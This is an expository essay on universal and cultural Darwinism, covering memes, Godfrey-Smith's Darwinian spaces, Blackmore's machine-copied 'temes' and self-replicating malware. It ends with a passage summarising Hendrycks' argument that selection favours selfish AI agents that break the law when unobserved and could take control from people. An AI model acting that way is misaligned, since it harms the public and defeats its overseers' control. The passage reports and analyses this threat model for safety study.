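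Researchers can tell guided variation from selection because guided variation works just as fast when everyone does the same thing, whereas selection slows down as differences disappear. Campbell might have answered that the judgement of farmers who choose a new sowing date came from earlier trial and error, but that would not make selection the cause of the new date. Purposeful change therefore limits any Darwinian account of culture, with or without memes, although models can include it.

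Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin, whose three conditions many cultural Darwinists relied on, rejected the whole approach in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999). They argued that it reduces history to individuals acquiring traits from one another and leaves out social power. If a government makes one language compulsory in schools, for instance, more children will speak it, and the Price equation will show a positive covariance between speaking the language and passing it on. But the grammar and vocabulary did not cause the spread, so this is not selection for any feature of the language. A modeller can add the government to the conditions that determine copying rates, but most of the explanation then lies in why the government made the language compulsory.

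### Replication, selection and attraction

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, sorted theories of culture into three nested classes. The widest class covers theories that treat culture as a population of items whose proportions change over time. Selection theories are a subset of these, in which some types are better than others at producing more of their own type. Replication theories, such as memetics, are a special case of selection theories, in which copying makes new items resemble old ones.

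Their own theory of attraction belongs to the widest class, because it covers how much each type contributes to every type in the next round, including types unlike itself. In the *Little Red Riding Hood* example with 10% of retellers changing the ending, 100 grim tellings lead to 108 grim ones and 12 happy ones if 100 happy tellings lead to 100 retellings. A theory of attraction has to include those 12 as well as the 108 and the 100, which are the main figures in a theory of selection.

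On this classification, the objections about units and exact copying count only against memes, since selection can act without discrete units or exact copies. The objections about reconstruction and purposeful change also count against the wider class of selection theories, to the extent that items regularly produce something unlike themselves. The circularity objection counts against every theory of selection, including those in biology, if nobody measures fitness separately from what actually spreads.

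Boudry defends memes for a narrower purpose. The philosopher Ruth Millikan had doubted that memes could have purposes different from those of people or their genes, since people use ideas for their own reasons. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) agree that there is no reason to suppose such purposes in most culture, and they reject the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. They use the word "parasite" only for certain systems of false belief, which cultural evolution has shaped in ways that promote the beliefs' own spread and harm the people who hold them. They don't count every biologically harmful custom as a parasite, since a couple who have fewer children in order to travel, for example, may be getting exactly what they want.

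*Comment on Boudry* (Dennett, 2018) compares memes to the lancet fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The fluke doesn't understand what it is doing, but evolution has shaped it to exploit the ant, and Dennett thought a meme could evolve to exploit people just as mindlessly. He still saw no need for a separate science of memes, just as nobody needs "predatorology" to study predators. Scientists repeat E=mc² because of its place in physics, and memes add nothing to that explanation, but they may help explain why people who barely understand the equation wear it on T-shirts.

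Boudry and Hofhuis's main example is the belief in witchcraft in early modern Europe. The harm this belief caused does not by itself favour memetics over gene-culture models, so the meme's-eye view has to explain why the belief's many harmful features fit together so well. For example, the belief that witches met in groups gave judges a reason to torture people for the names of accomplices. If such features appeared separately, and courts kept the ones that led to more trials without understanding their effect, selection could have produced the system without anyone designing it. If a few demonologists deliberately combined most of the features, their intentions would explain the fit better.

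## Degrees of Darwinian evolution: the general theory after memetics, 2002 to 2017

By 2005 few people still worked on memetics, but Henrich and Boyd had shown that natural selection could act on culture without discrete units or exact copies. Philosophers and economists therefore restated the general theory without memes. The most detailed restatement, Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), treats natural selection as a matter of degree.

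O'Connor (2012), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review with the same title as the book, explains why he did this. People expected short summaries such as Lewontin's to cover every genuine case of natural selection and also to describe a mechanism that is easy to follow. A simple description leaves out odd cases, while one that covers every case is too unwieldy to explain much. Godfrey-Smith defined a Darwinian population as any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and he distinguished three grades:

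- Minimal cases meet Lewontin's three conditions.
- Paradigm cases can also produce new and complex adaptations.
- Marginal cases only come close to meeting the conditions.

Two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds but never mutate are a minimal case of Darwinian evolution. The faster strain takes over, and then evolution stops. Bacteria that mutate can evolve new abilities. In an experiment that the American biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, one of twelve populations of *E. coli* became able to feed on citrate after about 31,000 generations, although the species normally cannot do so when oxygen is present. A grove of quaking aspens is harder to classify. The trees grow from a shared root system, so a new trunk might be an offspring or just another part of the same plant.

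### The dimensions of Darwinian space

Godfrey-Smith pictured populations as points in a space, with a dimension for each feature that affects how much selection can achieve. He listed five and said that the list was incomplete:

1. Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. It is too low in populations that suffer Eigen's error catastrophe.
2. Abundance of variation is how much the individuals differ.
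3. Competition is how far one individual's success reduces another's. Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth do not compete in this sense, but seedlings in a forest compete for a few sunny gaps.
4. Smoothness is high when small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness. A combination lock has no smoothness, because five correct digits out of six open it no further than none.
5. Dependence on intrinsic features is high when individuals succeed because of their own traits. If lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, the other twin's large family owes nothing to any difference between them.

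The dimensions interact. In another review of the book, titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Burian explains that a population can have strong heredity but low smoothness and little dependence on intrinsic features. Circumstances then determine which individuals reproduce, and the population drifts. Godfrey-Smith concluded that selection and drift are not opposing forces, since populations can lie anywhere between the two.

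The dimensions also help explain how selection produces new things as well as spreading old ones. Suppose a useful organ requires mutation A and then mutation B, and B appears in one individual in a million each generation. If 100 individuals have A, B will appear among them about once in 10,000 generations. If selection has spread A to ten million individuals, B will appear in about ten of them every generation. But this works only if A is useful without B, which requires some smoothness, and if offspring reliably inherit A.

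O'Connor doubts that anyone can measure the dimensions. Two populations could have the same average smoothness yet evolve very differently. In one, every change in a trait might have a moderate effect on fitness, while in the other, half the possible changes might have no effect and the other half drastic effects. Using more numbers would solve this problem but make the scheme less simple. Godfrey-Smith responded by falling back on rough scores, such as high, intermediate and low, and treating the space as an aid to thinking. The space can therefore show where a comparison with biology is weak, but it can't predict how fast a population will adapt.

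### Reproducers without replicators

Counting offspring requires knowing what counts as an individual, so Godfrey-Smith also classified the things that reproduce. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of smaller things that also reproduce, in this case cells. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, depends on machinery outside itself, which for a gene is the cell's.

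Godfrey-Smith used three more dimensions to compare collectives, which range from animals to buffalo herds. One is the bottleneck, or how small each new collective is when it begins. A mutation in a fertilised egg will be in every cell of the animal that grows from it, so animals can differ sharply from one another. If a new plant grows from a cutting of a thousand cells, a mutation in one of them affects only part of the plant. The other two are how far some members specialise in reproduction, as a queen termite does, and how closely the parts depend on one another. Animals usually score high on all three, and a herd scores low.

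These features can make the parts of a collective less Darwinian, which Godfrey-Smith called de-Darwinizing. Cells in an animal still vary and divide, but a liver cell, like Dawkins's dead-end replicators, has no descendants in the next generation of animals, however well it divides. Because its position in the body determines this, its success depends much less on its intrinsic features.

Godfrey-Smith rejected the view that evolution requires replicators. Suppose the tallest members of a population average 10 centimetres above the mean, only they breed, and half the variation in height is heritable in the sense breeders use. Their offspring will average about 5 centimetres above the old mean, although no child is a copy of either parent. On Earth the children do inherit genes, which are replicators, as Dawkins could point out, but the calculation would also hold if something else caused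 the resemblance. Discrete genes still help greatly, because they prevent the loss of variation that blending inheritance causes. Burian agrees with Godfrey-Smith that talk of genes having aims and benefits adds little but confusion.

### Bacteria, words, firms and cars

The following table places four populations in Darwinian space, using rough scores of the kind that Godfrey-Smith recommended.

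| | Bacteria in a flask | Words in a language | Firms in an industry | Car models on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High | High | Low, except in chains | Intermediate |
| Abundance of variation | High | High | Intermediate | Low |
| Competition | High once food is short | Intermediate | High | High |
| Smoothness | Fairly high | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | High | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate |
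| Reproduction | Simple | Scaffolded by speakers | Rare, since firms mostly grow or close | Scaffolded by designers and factories |

Bacteria can have both accurate copying and plenty of variation because there are so many of them. *E. coli* makes roughly one copying error in a thousand cell divisions, so a billion cells produce about a million new mutants each generation.

Words come closest to the bacteria. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's last major book, describes his explanation of why speakers copy words so accurately. Every language has a small set of distinct sounds, called phonemes, and listeners hear each speech sound as one of these, so they do not pass on a slightly odd pronunciation. Without phonemes, words would drift until they suffered Eigen's error catastrophe. But a word's success depends partly on who uses it, so words score lower than the bacteria for dependence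 on intrinsic features.

The scores change when the population consists of whole languages. Some languages have split repeatedly, so linguists can draw their family trees. Godfrey-Smith's 2010 lecture *Culture and Evolutionary Change* includes these trees among its cases. However, migration, conquest and schooling strongly influence which languages spread, so whole languages score low for dependence on intrinsic features.

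Firms compete fiercely but rarely produce new firms like themselves. A bakery chain comes closer to reproduction when it opens branches with the same recipes and training. Most firms only last, grow or close, so an industry can become more efficient as inefficient firms disappear, even if the efficient ones never reproduce.

Cars from one factory are nearly identical, but by Sperber's test they are not replicas of one another, because they all get their form from the same plans and machines. Car designs do have ancestors, because engineers borrow from earlier models. But engineers choose the changes, and one change, such as a longer wheelbase, can require dozens of others.

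### Generalised Darwinism in economics

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen applied Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors to business. In their account, firms are interactors, and the habits and routines that people follow at work are replicators. They came to think the name "universal Darwinism" was misleading, so they called their approach generalised Darwinism.

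In *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argued that explaining how complex populations of varied, replicating things evolve requires Darwinian principles. They denied that human intentions rule out a Darwinian explanation, or that Lamarckian inheritance would. Even if firms could pass on everything they learned, they would learn bad habits as well as good ones, and something would still have to remove the bad ones. They added that Darwinian principles are not enough, and that economists also need to know how particular institutions work.

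*In defence of generalized Darwinism* (2008), by Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues including Hull, responded to the common criticism that generalised Darwinism was just an analogy with biology. They argued that it is a generalisation, which identifies what biological and social evolution have in common and leaves the details open, whereas an analogy would start from genes and look for something like them in a firm. Nor does it reduce economics to biology, since economists can study how firms inherit routines without mentioning genes.

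Another objection is that a theory this general explains very little. Suppose two bakery chains each have half the market. Workers at one chain make 12 loaves an hour, and workers at the other make 8, so the average is 10. A year later the more productive chain has 60% of the market, and the other has learned to make 9 loaves an hour. The average, weighted by market share, is now 10.8. Without that improvement at the second chain, it would have been 10.4. In the Price equation, selection accounts for 0.4 loaves of the increase, and changes within firms account for the other 0.4.

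The calculation shows that competition accounts for only half the improvement. It does not show how the second chain learned to make more bread, a question the general theory leaves to people who study bakeries. The chain might have hired its rival's manager, bought a better oven or found a faster method by accident.

The American economist Richard Nelson, who had helped found modern evolutionary economics, took a middle position in 2007. He accepted that variation and selection drive much of the change in technology and business, but thought a universal theory had to allow for the ways these processes differ from biological evolution, including the large part that human purposes play. He saw the Darwinian scheme mainly as a guide to asking questions.

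The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes objected more strongly. In biology, mutations arise regardless of whether selection will favour them. In business, managers try to predict what customers want and drop many ideas before testing them, so variation and selection are not independent. Witt and Cordes preferred a "continuity hypothesis". On this view, natural selection produced human abilities such as learning and foresight, and economic change continued from there by different mechanisms.

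Hodgson and Knudsen can answer that foresight is imperfect. Managers with good reasons for their plans still fail, and competition still affects which plans survive. This shows that selection can operate alongside purpose, but not how much it explains. If managers could predict perfectly what would sell, every firm would make the right product from the start and selection would explain nothing. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* says that one can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, so what matters is whether that definition is useful. In the bakery example, it is useful for explaining the half of the improvement that came from competition.

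### The reach of universal Darwinism

Scientists have used Darwin's ideas to explain processes as different as immunity and the origin of physical constants. In the 1950s the Australian biologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the immune system selects among cells that already differ. Immunologists have since confirmed this for B-cells, whose rapid adaptation during an infection fits Lewontin's conditions.

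Gerald Edelman, an American biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, applied a similar idea to the brain in *Neural Darwinism* (1987). As a brain develops, groups of nerve cells form different connections. Experience then strengthens the useful connections, while the others weaken. This is variation followed by selection, but a successful group does not produce new groups that inherit its connections. Chrisantha Fernando and Eörs Szathmáry later suggested that brains might copy patterns from one set of neurons to another. If researchers found such copying, it would supply the missing heredity.

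In 1992 the physicist Lee Smolin proposed that a new universe begins inside each black hole, with physical constants slightly different from its parent's. Universes that form more black holes would then have more offspring, and most universes would have constants that favour black holes. The scheme meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but only because Smolin assumed that it did, and nobody has seen a universe reproduce. Like bacteria in unlimited broth, the universes would not compete for anything. Smolin did derive a testable prediction that no neutron star would be heavier than about 1.6 times the Sun's mass, but astronomers have since measured several at about twice the Sun's mass.

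Wojciech Zurek proposed quantum Darwinism to explain why people agree about the objects around them, although quantum theory allows particles to be in a combination of several states. Light that bounces off a chair carries away many separate records of the chair's position, so people who intercept different records see it in the same place. Some states can leave many such records, while contact with the surroundings destroys the more exotic combinations. The theory therefore includes copying, and some states leave more copies than others, but the records do not produce generations of slightly different records that could accumulate improvements.

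| Process | Variation | Heredity | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune-cell selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural Darwinism | Yes | No, unless brains copy patterns | No, groups only strengthen or weaken |
| Cosmological natural selection | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Quantum Darwinism | Yes, among possible states | Copies, but no line of descent | Some states leave more records |

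Only immune-cell selection is known to meet all the conditions. Edelman's theory could still be right about how brains learn, and Zurek's about how chairs come to have definite positions, because neither needs natural selection in Lewontin's sense. But calling these theories Darwinian gives no reason to expect adaptations to accumulate gradually, as they do in living things.

### Dennett and the de-Darwinizing of culture

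Dennett adopted Godfrey-Smith's spaces because they let him keep memes without claiming that all culture evolves blindly. In his talk *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change* (2013), he argued that culture began as a thoroughly Darwinian process and gradually became less so. In his account, words spread among people who hardly understood them and had not adopted them for any foreseen benefit, and the words gave those people new abilities. Eventually people could criticise their own culture and plan changes to it.

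*Mental Evolution* describes the three dimensions that Dennett used in his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*: how well people understand a change, how much chance is involved in finding it, and how far someone directs it from above. Small shifts in pronunciation are at the Darwinian corner, because speakers make them by accident, often without noticing. A proof in number theory is near the opposite corner. Dennett's own example of top-down design was Alan Turing's computer, which existed as an idea and a set of drawings before anyone built it. He also quoted Picasso's boast that he found without searching, and replied that this was not true of Picasso or anyone else.

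Many cases fall in between. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered brain cells that respond to lines because a glass slide in their projector happened to have a crack in it. Their discovery involved a lot of luck but also a high degree of comprehension. A company's computer search of medical data, which leaves little to chance, might find that a cancer drug also prevents dementia without anyone at the company understanding why.

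Dennett's best evidence for blind cultural evolution comes from practices that work although nobody knows why. *Mental Evolution* gives an example from Joseph Henrich's work. In the nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in Australia made flour from a tough fern, following an elaborate recipe to make it safe to eat. Mixing in ash was crucial, but nobody knew exactly which steps mattered. People aren't born knowing such a recipe and couldn't have reasoned it out, so selection among recipes is a plausible explanation. It would be more convincing with evidence that groups used different recipes and that better ones spread.

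Godfrey-Smith drew a slightly different space at a workshop that Dennett organised in Santa Fe in 2014. He thought that culture is more Darwinian when people understand little, when no central authority controls change, and when change happens in small steps (*SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*). If people are clever enough to recognise good options for themselves, improvements can accumulate without imitation and selection. He added that a highly centralised society can still learn by trial and error, but it then resembles one animal learning rather than a population evolving.

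Richerson objected to Dennett's thesis in comments on *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution*, Dennett's introduction to the workshop. He called Silicon Valley a "Darwinian pressure cooker" in which engineers look for small improvements to existing designs, new companies recombine them, and ruthless markets select among the products. Dennett replied that this was closer to what Darwin called methodical selection, because engineers' assumptions narrow the search before it begins and people who know what they are looking for test the results. Both can be right, since Silicon Valley scores high on competition but its engineers produce variants that are far from blind.

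In his comment on Boudry, Dennett wrote that natural selection ultimately governs even deliberately designed memes, as it does domesticated animals and genetically modified plants. A company can hire someone to design a slogan, for example, but it can't make people repeat it, so foresight may explain most of the slogan's origin but much less of its spread.

This answers Pinker's complaint that people invent too much of their culture deliberately for natural selection to explain it. Dennett could say that inventors work with words, numbers and techniques that evolved earlier without much planning. *Mental Evolution* partly accepts this answer. It is tentatively more open to using the word "meme" even where natural selection plays no role, but suggests that meme theory will probably always apply mainly where comprehension is low and copying is strict.

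In the last chapter of his book, Dennett considered whether the trend had begun to reverse. Engineers now use algorithms that select car designs for reasons nobody can fully state, so parts of culture may be becoming more Darwinian again. Dennett feared that people would no longer understand the things they made, though he was not worried about runaway AI. At Santa Fe, Blackmore had already denied that culture was becoming less Darwinian. She argued that technology had increased the share of copying that was accurate, and that automated systems for search and evaluation were beginning to take over the designer's role.

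## Blackmore's third replicator, 2008 to 2021

Blackmore's claim at Santa Fe that automated systems were taking over the designer's role came from a theory she had begun in 2007. Until then she had called websites and gadgets memes, just like songs and skills, because she could find no principled way to separate them. She changed her mind while writing *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), a chapter for a NASA book about culture in the cosmos. In it she used "temes", short for technological memes, to mean information that technology copies without human brains. She presented the idea at the TED conference in California in February 2008. *Tremes*, her list of talks and articles, includes interviews about it from 2016, 2017 and 2021.

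### From genes to memes to temes

Blackmore set out the argument most clearly in a 2010 essay, *Temes*, published with a long discussion between her and her readers. It has three steps:

1. Imitation released a second replicator. When our ancestors began to copy sounds, skills and habits from one another, memes began to evolve alongside genes.
2. One replicator can build on the products of another. Genes built bodies, and one kind of body, the human one, became the machinery that copies memes.
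3. Machines are releasing a third replicator. People built computers to store and spread memes, and computers are beginning to copy, vary and select digital information without people.

The third step relies on Blackmore's distinction between copying a product and copying the instructions for it, which she also applied to factory goods. Someone who likes a friend's table usually buys one from the same factory, which makes tables from its plans rather than by copying the ones in people's homes. Blackmore concluded that factory goods are vehicles for memes, much as bodies are vehicles for genes. Most are inert, but a computer can also copy information, so it could copy temes as the human body copied memes.

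The parallel is imperfect. Memes arose in apes that could already grow and breed without them, whereas computers don't reproduce and have to be built and powered by people. Blackmore herself noticed a related gap in that organisms contain the machinery that copies their genes, while books depend on separate printing presses.

Blackmore was never happy with the word "teme", which people confused with "team". In *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes* she asked for a better one and received dozens of suggestions. In 2013 she decided to keep "teme", but a year later she switched to "treme", short for "tertiary meme", which she had first offered in 2009. She called the switch "a little memetic experiment".

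### Blackmore's test

In her TED lecture *Memes and "temes"* (2008), Blackmore said that true temes require variation, selection and copying "all done outside of humans". Writing moved the storage of memes out of the brain about 5,000 years ago, and printing later moved copying from hands to presses. But people still wrote the books and chose which to buy or reprint. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), she therefore classed printing presses and telephones as carrying out only one or two of the three operations.

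She did not always apply the test strictly. In her summary of the TED lecture she wrote that we already had plenty of temes, including the information that books and phones copy. In 2010 Alan Winfield, who worked with robots in Bristol, asked for a rigorous definition of a teme, and she offered two: "information copied, varied and selected by machine", or the replicator involved when machines do this to digital information.

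Winfield's robots watch and listen to one another, imperfectly imitate what they observe, and choose which of the observed behaviours to perform. Their behaviours are temes under the wider of these definitions but not the narrower one, because movements and sounds aren't digital information.

The following table applies the test to five kinds of digital copying.

| Case | Who copies | What varies | Who selects |
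|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded file | Computers, when a person sends it | Nothing, unless someone edits it | People |
| Search-engine ranking | The search engine | The combination of pages in each list | Ranking software, guided partly by people's links and searches |
| Automatically recombined text | The program | The choice and order of passages | People or ranking software |
| Computer virus or worm | The program itself | Usually nothing that later copies inherit | Security software and weaknesses in the computers it reaches |
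| Evolutionary algorithm | The program | Designs, through random changes | The program, by a standard that a person wrote |

Blackmore agreed with Winfield that nearly everything on the internet in 2010 was, like a forwarded file, a meme in a new medium. She guessed that the amount of information that machines copied, varied and selected was tiny but growing.

Her favourite example was the search engine. In her 2009 New Scientist article, she argued that Google performs all three operations, because it copies information, selects some of it and combines the selections in new ways. However, these operations don't form a line of descent, because each new search starts from Google's index of the web, not from the last list of results. High-ranking pages do attract more links, which can raise their rank further, but this makes existing pages more prominent without producing new versions of them.

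A program that recombines old essays, as language models now do far more fluently, produces variation but need not select anything. Combined with a search engine, it could also select. For example, a spam program could make 1,000 web pages by shuffling paragraphs, find the ten that rank highest and build the next 1,000 from those. Over many rounds, the pages would become better suited to the ranking formula, even if nobody read them. Blackmore listed automatically generated spam sites among the possible beginnings of temes, and this version would pass her test. But a person would have chosen the program's goal, and the search company could change its formula.

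Evolutionary algorithms had passed Blackmore's test long before 2008. An engineer can have a computer make random changes to a design, simulate the results, keep the best and repeat, but the engineer still decides what counts as best. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray removed that standard in Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves with random errors. When the memory filled up, the system mostly deleted the oldest programs. Parasitic programs soon evolved that were too short to copy themselves, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had designed these parasites, but Ray could still switch the whole system off, so a system can pass Blackmore's test while people remain in control of it.

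It can also be unclear whether people or machines do the selecting. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* gives the example of software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements to suit each user's history. If such software repeats the versions that people click on most, it carries out the selection, but people's tastes determine which versions spread, so people are still the environment to which the advertisements adapt.

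### Computer viruses and worms

A computer virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, and a worm spreads from one computer to another across a network. When nonzerosum.games retold Blackmore's theory, a reader called the self-replicating virus the obvious example of a teme and asked whether such programs needed a new word. Blackmore had been more cautious in 2010, when she mentioned only "some worms and viruses that are abandoned by their creators", and only as possible beginnings.

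An abandoned computer worm may go on copying itself for years, but its copies hardly vary. If a worm is 80,000 bits long and computers miscopy one bit in a trillion after error checking, only about one copy in 12.5 million will contain a mistake. One reader pointed out in the 2010 discussion that a program with errors will usually not run at all. Bacteria make copying errors far more often, and many of their mutants survive. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a worm has very high fidelity but almost no variation and little smoothness.

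Many computer viruses change their appearance. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of itself with a new key each time it makes a copy, so security software can't recognise it by a fixed pattern of bytes. Suppose a scanner recognises half the copies and deletes them. All the survivors have patterns the scanner misses, but their own copies get new patterns at random, so it recognises half of those as well. In the Price equation, selection raises the share of undetected copies from 50% to 100%, and transmission brings it back to 50%. The virus never gets better at evading the scanner, because its copies don't inherit the successful patterns. A few viruses also rewrite their own instructions, and later copies can inherit some of these changes, but their programmers design the rewriting so that the program still does the same thing.

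People have usually been the source of improvements to computer viruses and worms. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red attacked web servers at addresses it generated from a fixed starting number. Every copy therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, and the worm spread slowly. About a week later, a version with random starting numbers infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. This was selection, because the new version was fitter and its copies inherited the advantage, but a programmer almost certainly introduced the useful variation.

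Boudry finds the history of such programs reassuring. He told a reader of his blog that viruses and worms are a natural experiment in self-propagating software. They have been spreading and "constantly mutating" since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack, yet they have not come close to taking over the internet. Boudry expects a permanent arms race between malware and the security industry, which neither side will win decisively.

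This is good evidence against the idea that any replicator copied by machines must run out of control. It is weaker evidence about what selection could do, since most of the mutation Boudry mentions is either disguise that copies don't inherit or the work of programmers. The experiment has mainly tested whether defenders can contain self-copying programs that people improve by hand, rather than programs whose own copying produces useful, heritable changes.

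### Wilkins, Novella and the 2010 discussion

The philosopher John Wilkins, once an enthusiast for memes, criticised Blackmore's New Scientist article in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He argued that Dawkins had based the replicator on the digital code of genes, and that culture contains hardly anything like it. If people copy the habit of wearing a baseball cap backwards, for example, nobody can say how many degrees of turn they are copying. Like Godfrey-Smith, Wilkins preferred to speak of reproducers. He recalled a school project that had extracted pure DNA, which sat in the test tube as white goo and did not replicate because there was no cell to copy it.

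Wilkins's point about digital codes is stronger against memes than against temes, since computer files are digital and computers copy them exactly. His point about machinery applies to both. A file on a disk is as inert as DNA in a tube, so anyone who claims that files evolve has to include the computers that copy them and the people who own those computers. Blackmore could accept this, because she also held that replicators evolve together with the machinery that copies them. In the 2010 essay she answered the familiar complaints about units and lines of descent by saying that some memes are discrete and some form lineages.

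Wilkins also saw nothing momentous about a *third* replicator. He wrote that every new species is a new way for physical things to evolve, and that people exaggerate the importance of whatever comes from human beings. Blackmore could answer that she was counting new kinds of copying, and that a new species still copies its DNA in the old way. But this does not show that the third kind will matter as much as the first two.

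The neurologist Steven Novella was more sympathetic. In *Memes and the Singularity* (2009) he agreed that computers increasingly create and select information, but thought people still complete the cycle by giving it a context and a use. Blackmore had written that search results also go to other programs, without passing through a human brain. A price-comparison program, for example, might query a search engine thousands of times before anyone saw a result. But its owner would have little reason to keep running it if nobody ever used the results.

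Novella also doubted that anyone could tell exactly when machines had crossed the line, especially if people merged with them. Blackmore had already conceded that the point "may never be precisely pinned down". This vagueness makes her theory harder to test but does not refute it, since Godfrey-Smith's account of Darwinian populations also has blurred boundaries.

In the 2010 discussion, Hans-Cees Speel asked what was special about temes, since institutions such as governments and religions also produce results that nobody intended. Blackmore admitted that she had wondered about this for years: "My intuition suggested something new but logic found no reason why." She had gone back to first principles and decided that a new replicator needs a new means of copying, varying and selecting. People still do all of this for institutions, so institutions consist of memes. Her answer defines temes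 clearly, but it does not show that they would be harder to control than institutions.

William Benzon, who writes about cultural evolution, thought that temes would require machines to operate largely on their own, and he was not sure that any did. He suggested, as a thought experiment, a 1980 NASA proposal for a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. Blackmore called this a nice example but noted that it assumed people would keep overall control, and she doubted they could.

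She was less sure whether temes already existed. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014), she said she did not know whether any information yet went through all the essential processes without human intervention, and that by definition we would not know about it, except through its use of energy and computing power. This doesn't follow, because people can observe a process without taking part in it. Biologists watch bacteria evolve, and an engineer can record what a program copies without choosing what it copies.

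A year later Blackmore sounded much more certain. In a 2015 article for the Guardian, which Adom Online republished as *It's too late to give machines ethics*, she wrote that temes were "already evolving way beyond our control". Google was again her main example. She also mentioned programs that mix parts of other programs, but did not identify any that had become better at spreading as a result.

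### Why a new replicator might endanger its hosts

Blackmore called humans a "Pandoran" species, after the woman in Greek myth who released the world's evils from a box. She thought each new replicator threatens whatever copies it, much as a parasite threatens its host, because replicators multiply when conditions allow, whatever the effect on anything else. On her account, memes drove the growth of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight. She suggested that memes could have killed off our ancestors, and perhaps did kill off related species.

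Blackmore imagined several outcomes for a planet with three replicators. The third could destroy all life and itself, or kill only the species that released it. It could also outlive everything else if machines became able to repair and reproduce themselves. All three replicators could coexist, or people could merge with their machines. In *The Next Replicator* (2015), she compared people to mitochondria, which were once independent cells and now supply energy to the larger cells that absorbed them.

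Blackmore even used replicators to explain why we have not heard from other civilisations. She proposed this equation:

N = n × fR1 × fR2 × fR3 × L

Here N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy that could communicate with us, and n is the number of planets. fR1 is the fraction of planets on which a first replicator survives, fR2 is the fraction of those on which a second also survives, and fR3 is the fraction of those on which a third does. L is the fraction of a planet's life for which the third replicator lasts. With 100 billion planets and 1% for each of the four fractions, N is 1,000. With 0.1% for each, it is only 0.1. Blackmore acknowledged that nobody knows enough to estimate most of these numbers, so the equation organises her guesses but provides no evidence that new replicators are dangerous.

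The comparison with parasites is more informative. A parasite that passes only from parent to child needs its host to live long enough to have children, so selection tends to keep it mild. A parasite that passes between strangers can do more harm and still spread. Blackmore thought that early memes mostly passed down through families, whereas people now get many from their peers, which might make memes more dangerous.

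On this argument, the danger depends on how a replicator spreads, not on whether it is the second or the third. Temes could spread between computers as easily as between strangers, but they would also need people to keep building and powering those computers. Variants that quickly ruined their hosts would lose their means of copying. This would not guarantee safety, because selection cannot act on harm that has not yet happened. A variant can spread through a whole population before the harm becomes fatal, as Lewontin found with gene variants that can wipe out a small population of mice.

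At TED, Blackmore also said that temes were using people to suck up the planet's resources and produce more computers. Neuroanthropology's *We hate memes, pass it on…* (2008) accused her of giving temes drives and desires, and of denying that people had created the internet. The second charge rests on a misquotation. Blackmore was disputing why people built the internet when she told the audience not to think that they had created it "for our own benefit". Zuckerman's *ted2008 memes and temes* (2008), an account of the lecture written the same day, includes those words.

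Even so, the people who built it had purposes of their own, such as sharing research and selling things. These purposes are enough to explain why they used energy and raw materials. The environmental damage Blackmore described is real, but it would look the same without temes, so it is not evidence for them.

### New replicators, old memes or a forecast

Any file is already a replicator by Dawkins's definition, because computers copy it. People still vary and select most files, so these are most simply described as memes in a new medium. Evolutionary algorithms and Tierra contain temes in Blackmore's strict sense, but these existed years before she coined the word and have stayed within limits that people set.

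Her larger claim, that temes will spread through the world's computers and stop needing people, is a forecast. She presented the most extreme version that way herself, telling the TED audience that self-replicating machines were coming but "we're not there yet". Universal Darwinism supports only the conditional claim that if programs pass on changes that affect how often machines copy them, the more successful versions will become more common. The theory does not predict whether such changes will be frequent enough for adaptations to build up, or whether the machines' owners will be able to stop them.

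In 2010 Blackmore wrote that the real test of her idea would be whether it produced useful, testable predictions. One such prediction is that some program left to copy itself across a network will accumulate inherited changes that no programmer wrote and that make it spread faster. Neither the Code Red worm nor polymorphic viruses did this.

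## The argument that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, 2023 to 2025

Blackmore forecast that machine-copied information would escape human control, but she couldn't identify a program that was doing so. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made an argument that doesn't depend on finding such a program. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is mainly about future AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision, and how firms and governments will choose among them.

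He imagines companies giving their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with limits. Most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but less responsible ones tell them not to get caught breaking it. The two kinds of agent usually behave alike. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody is watching, the less restricted agent does better, so its owner prospers and other companies copy it.

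The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between firms and between states will make this selection strong.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature will not protect humans from AI systems.

Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to them.

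### Lewontin's conditions and competition

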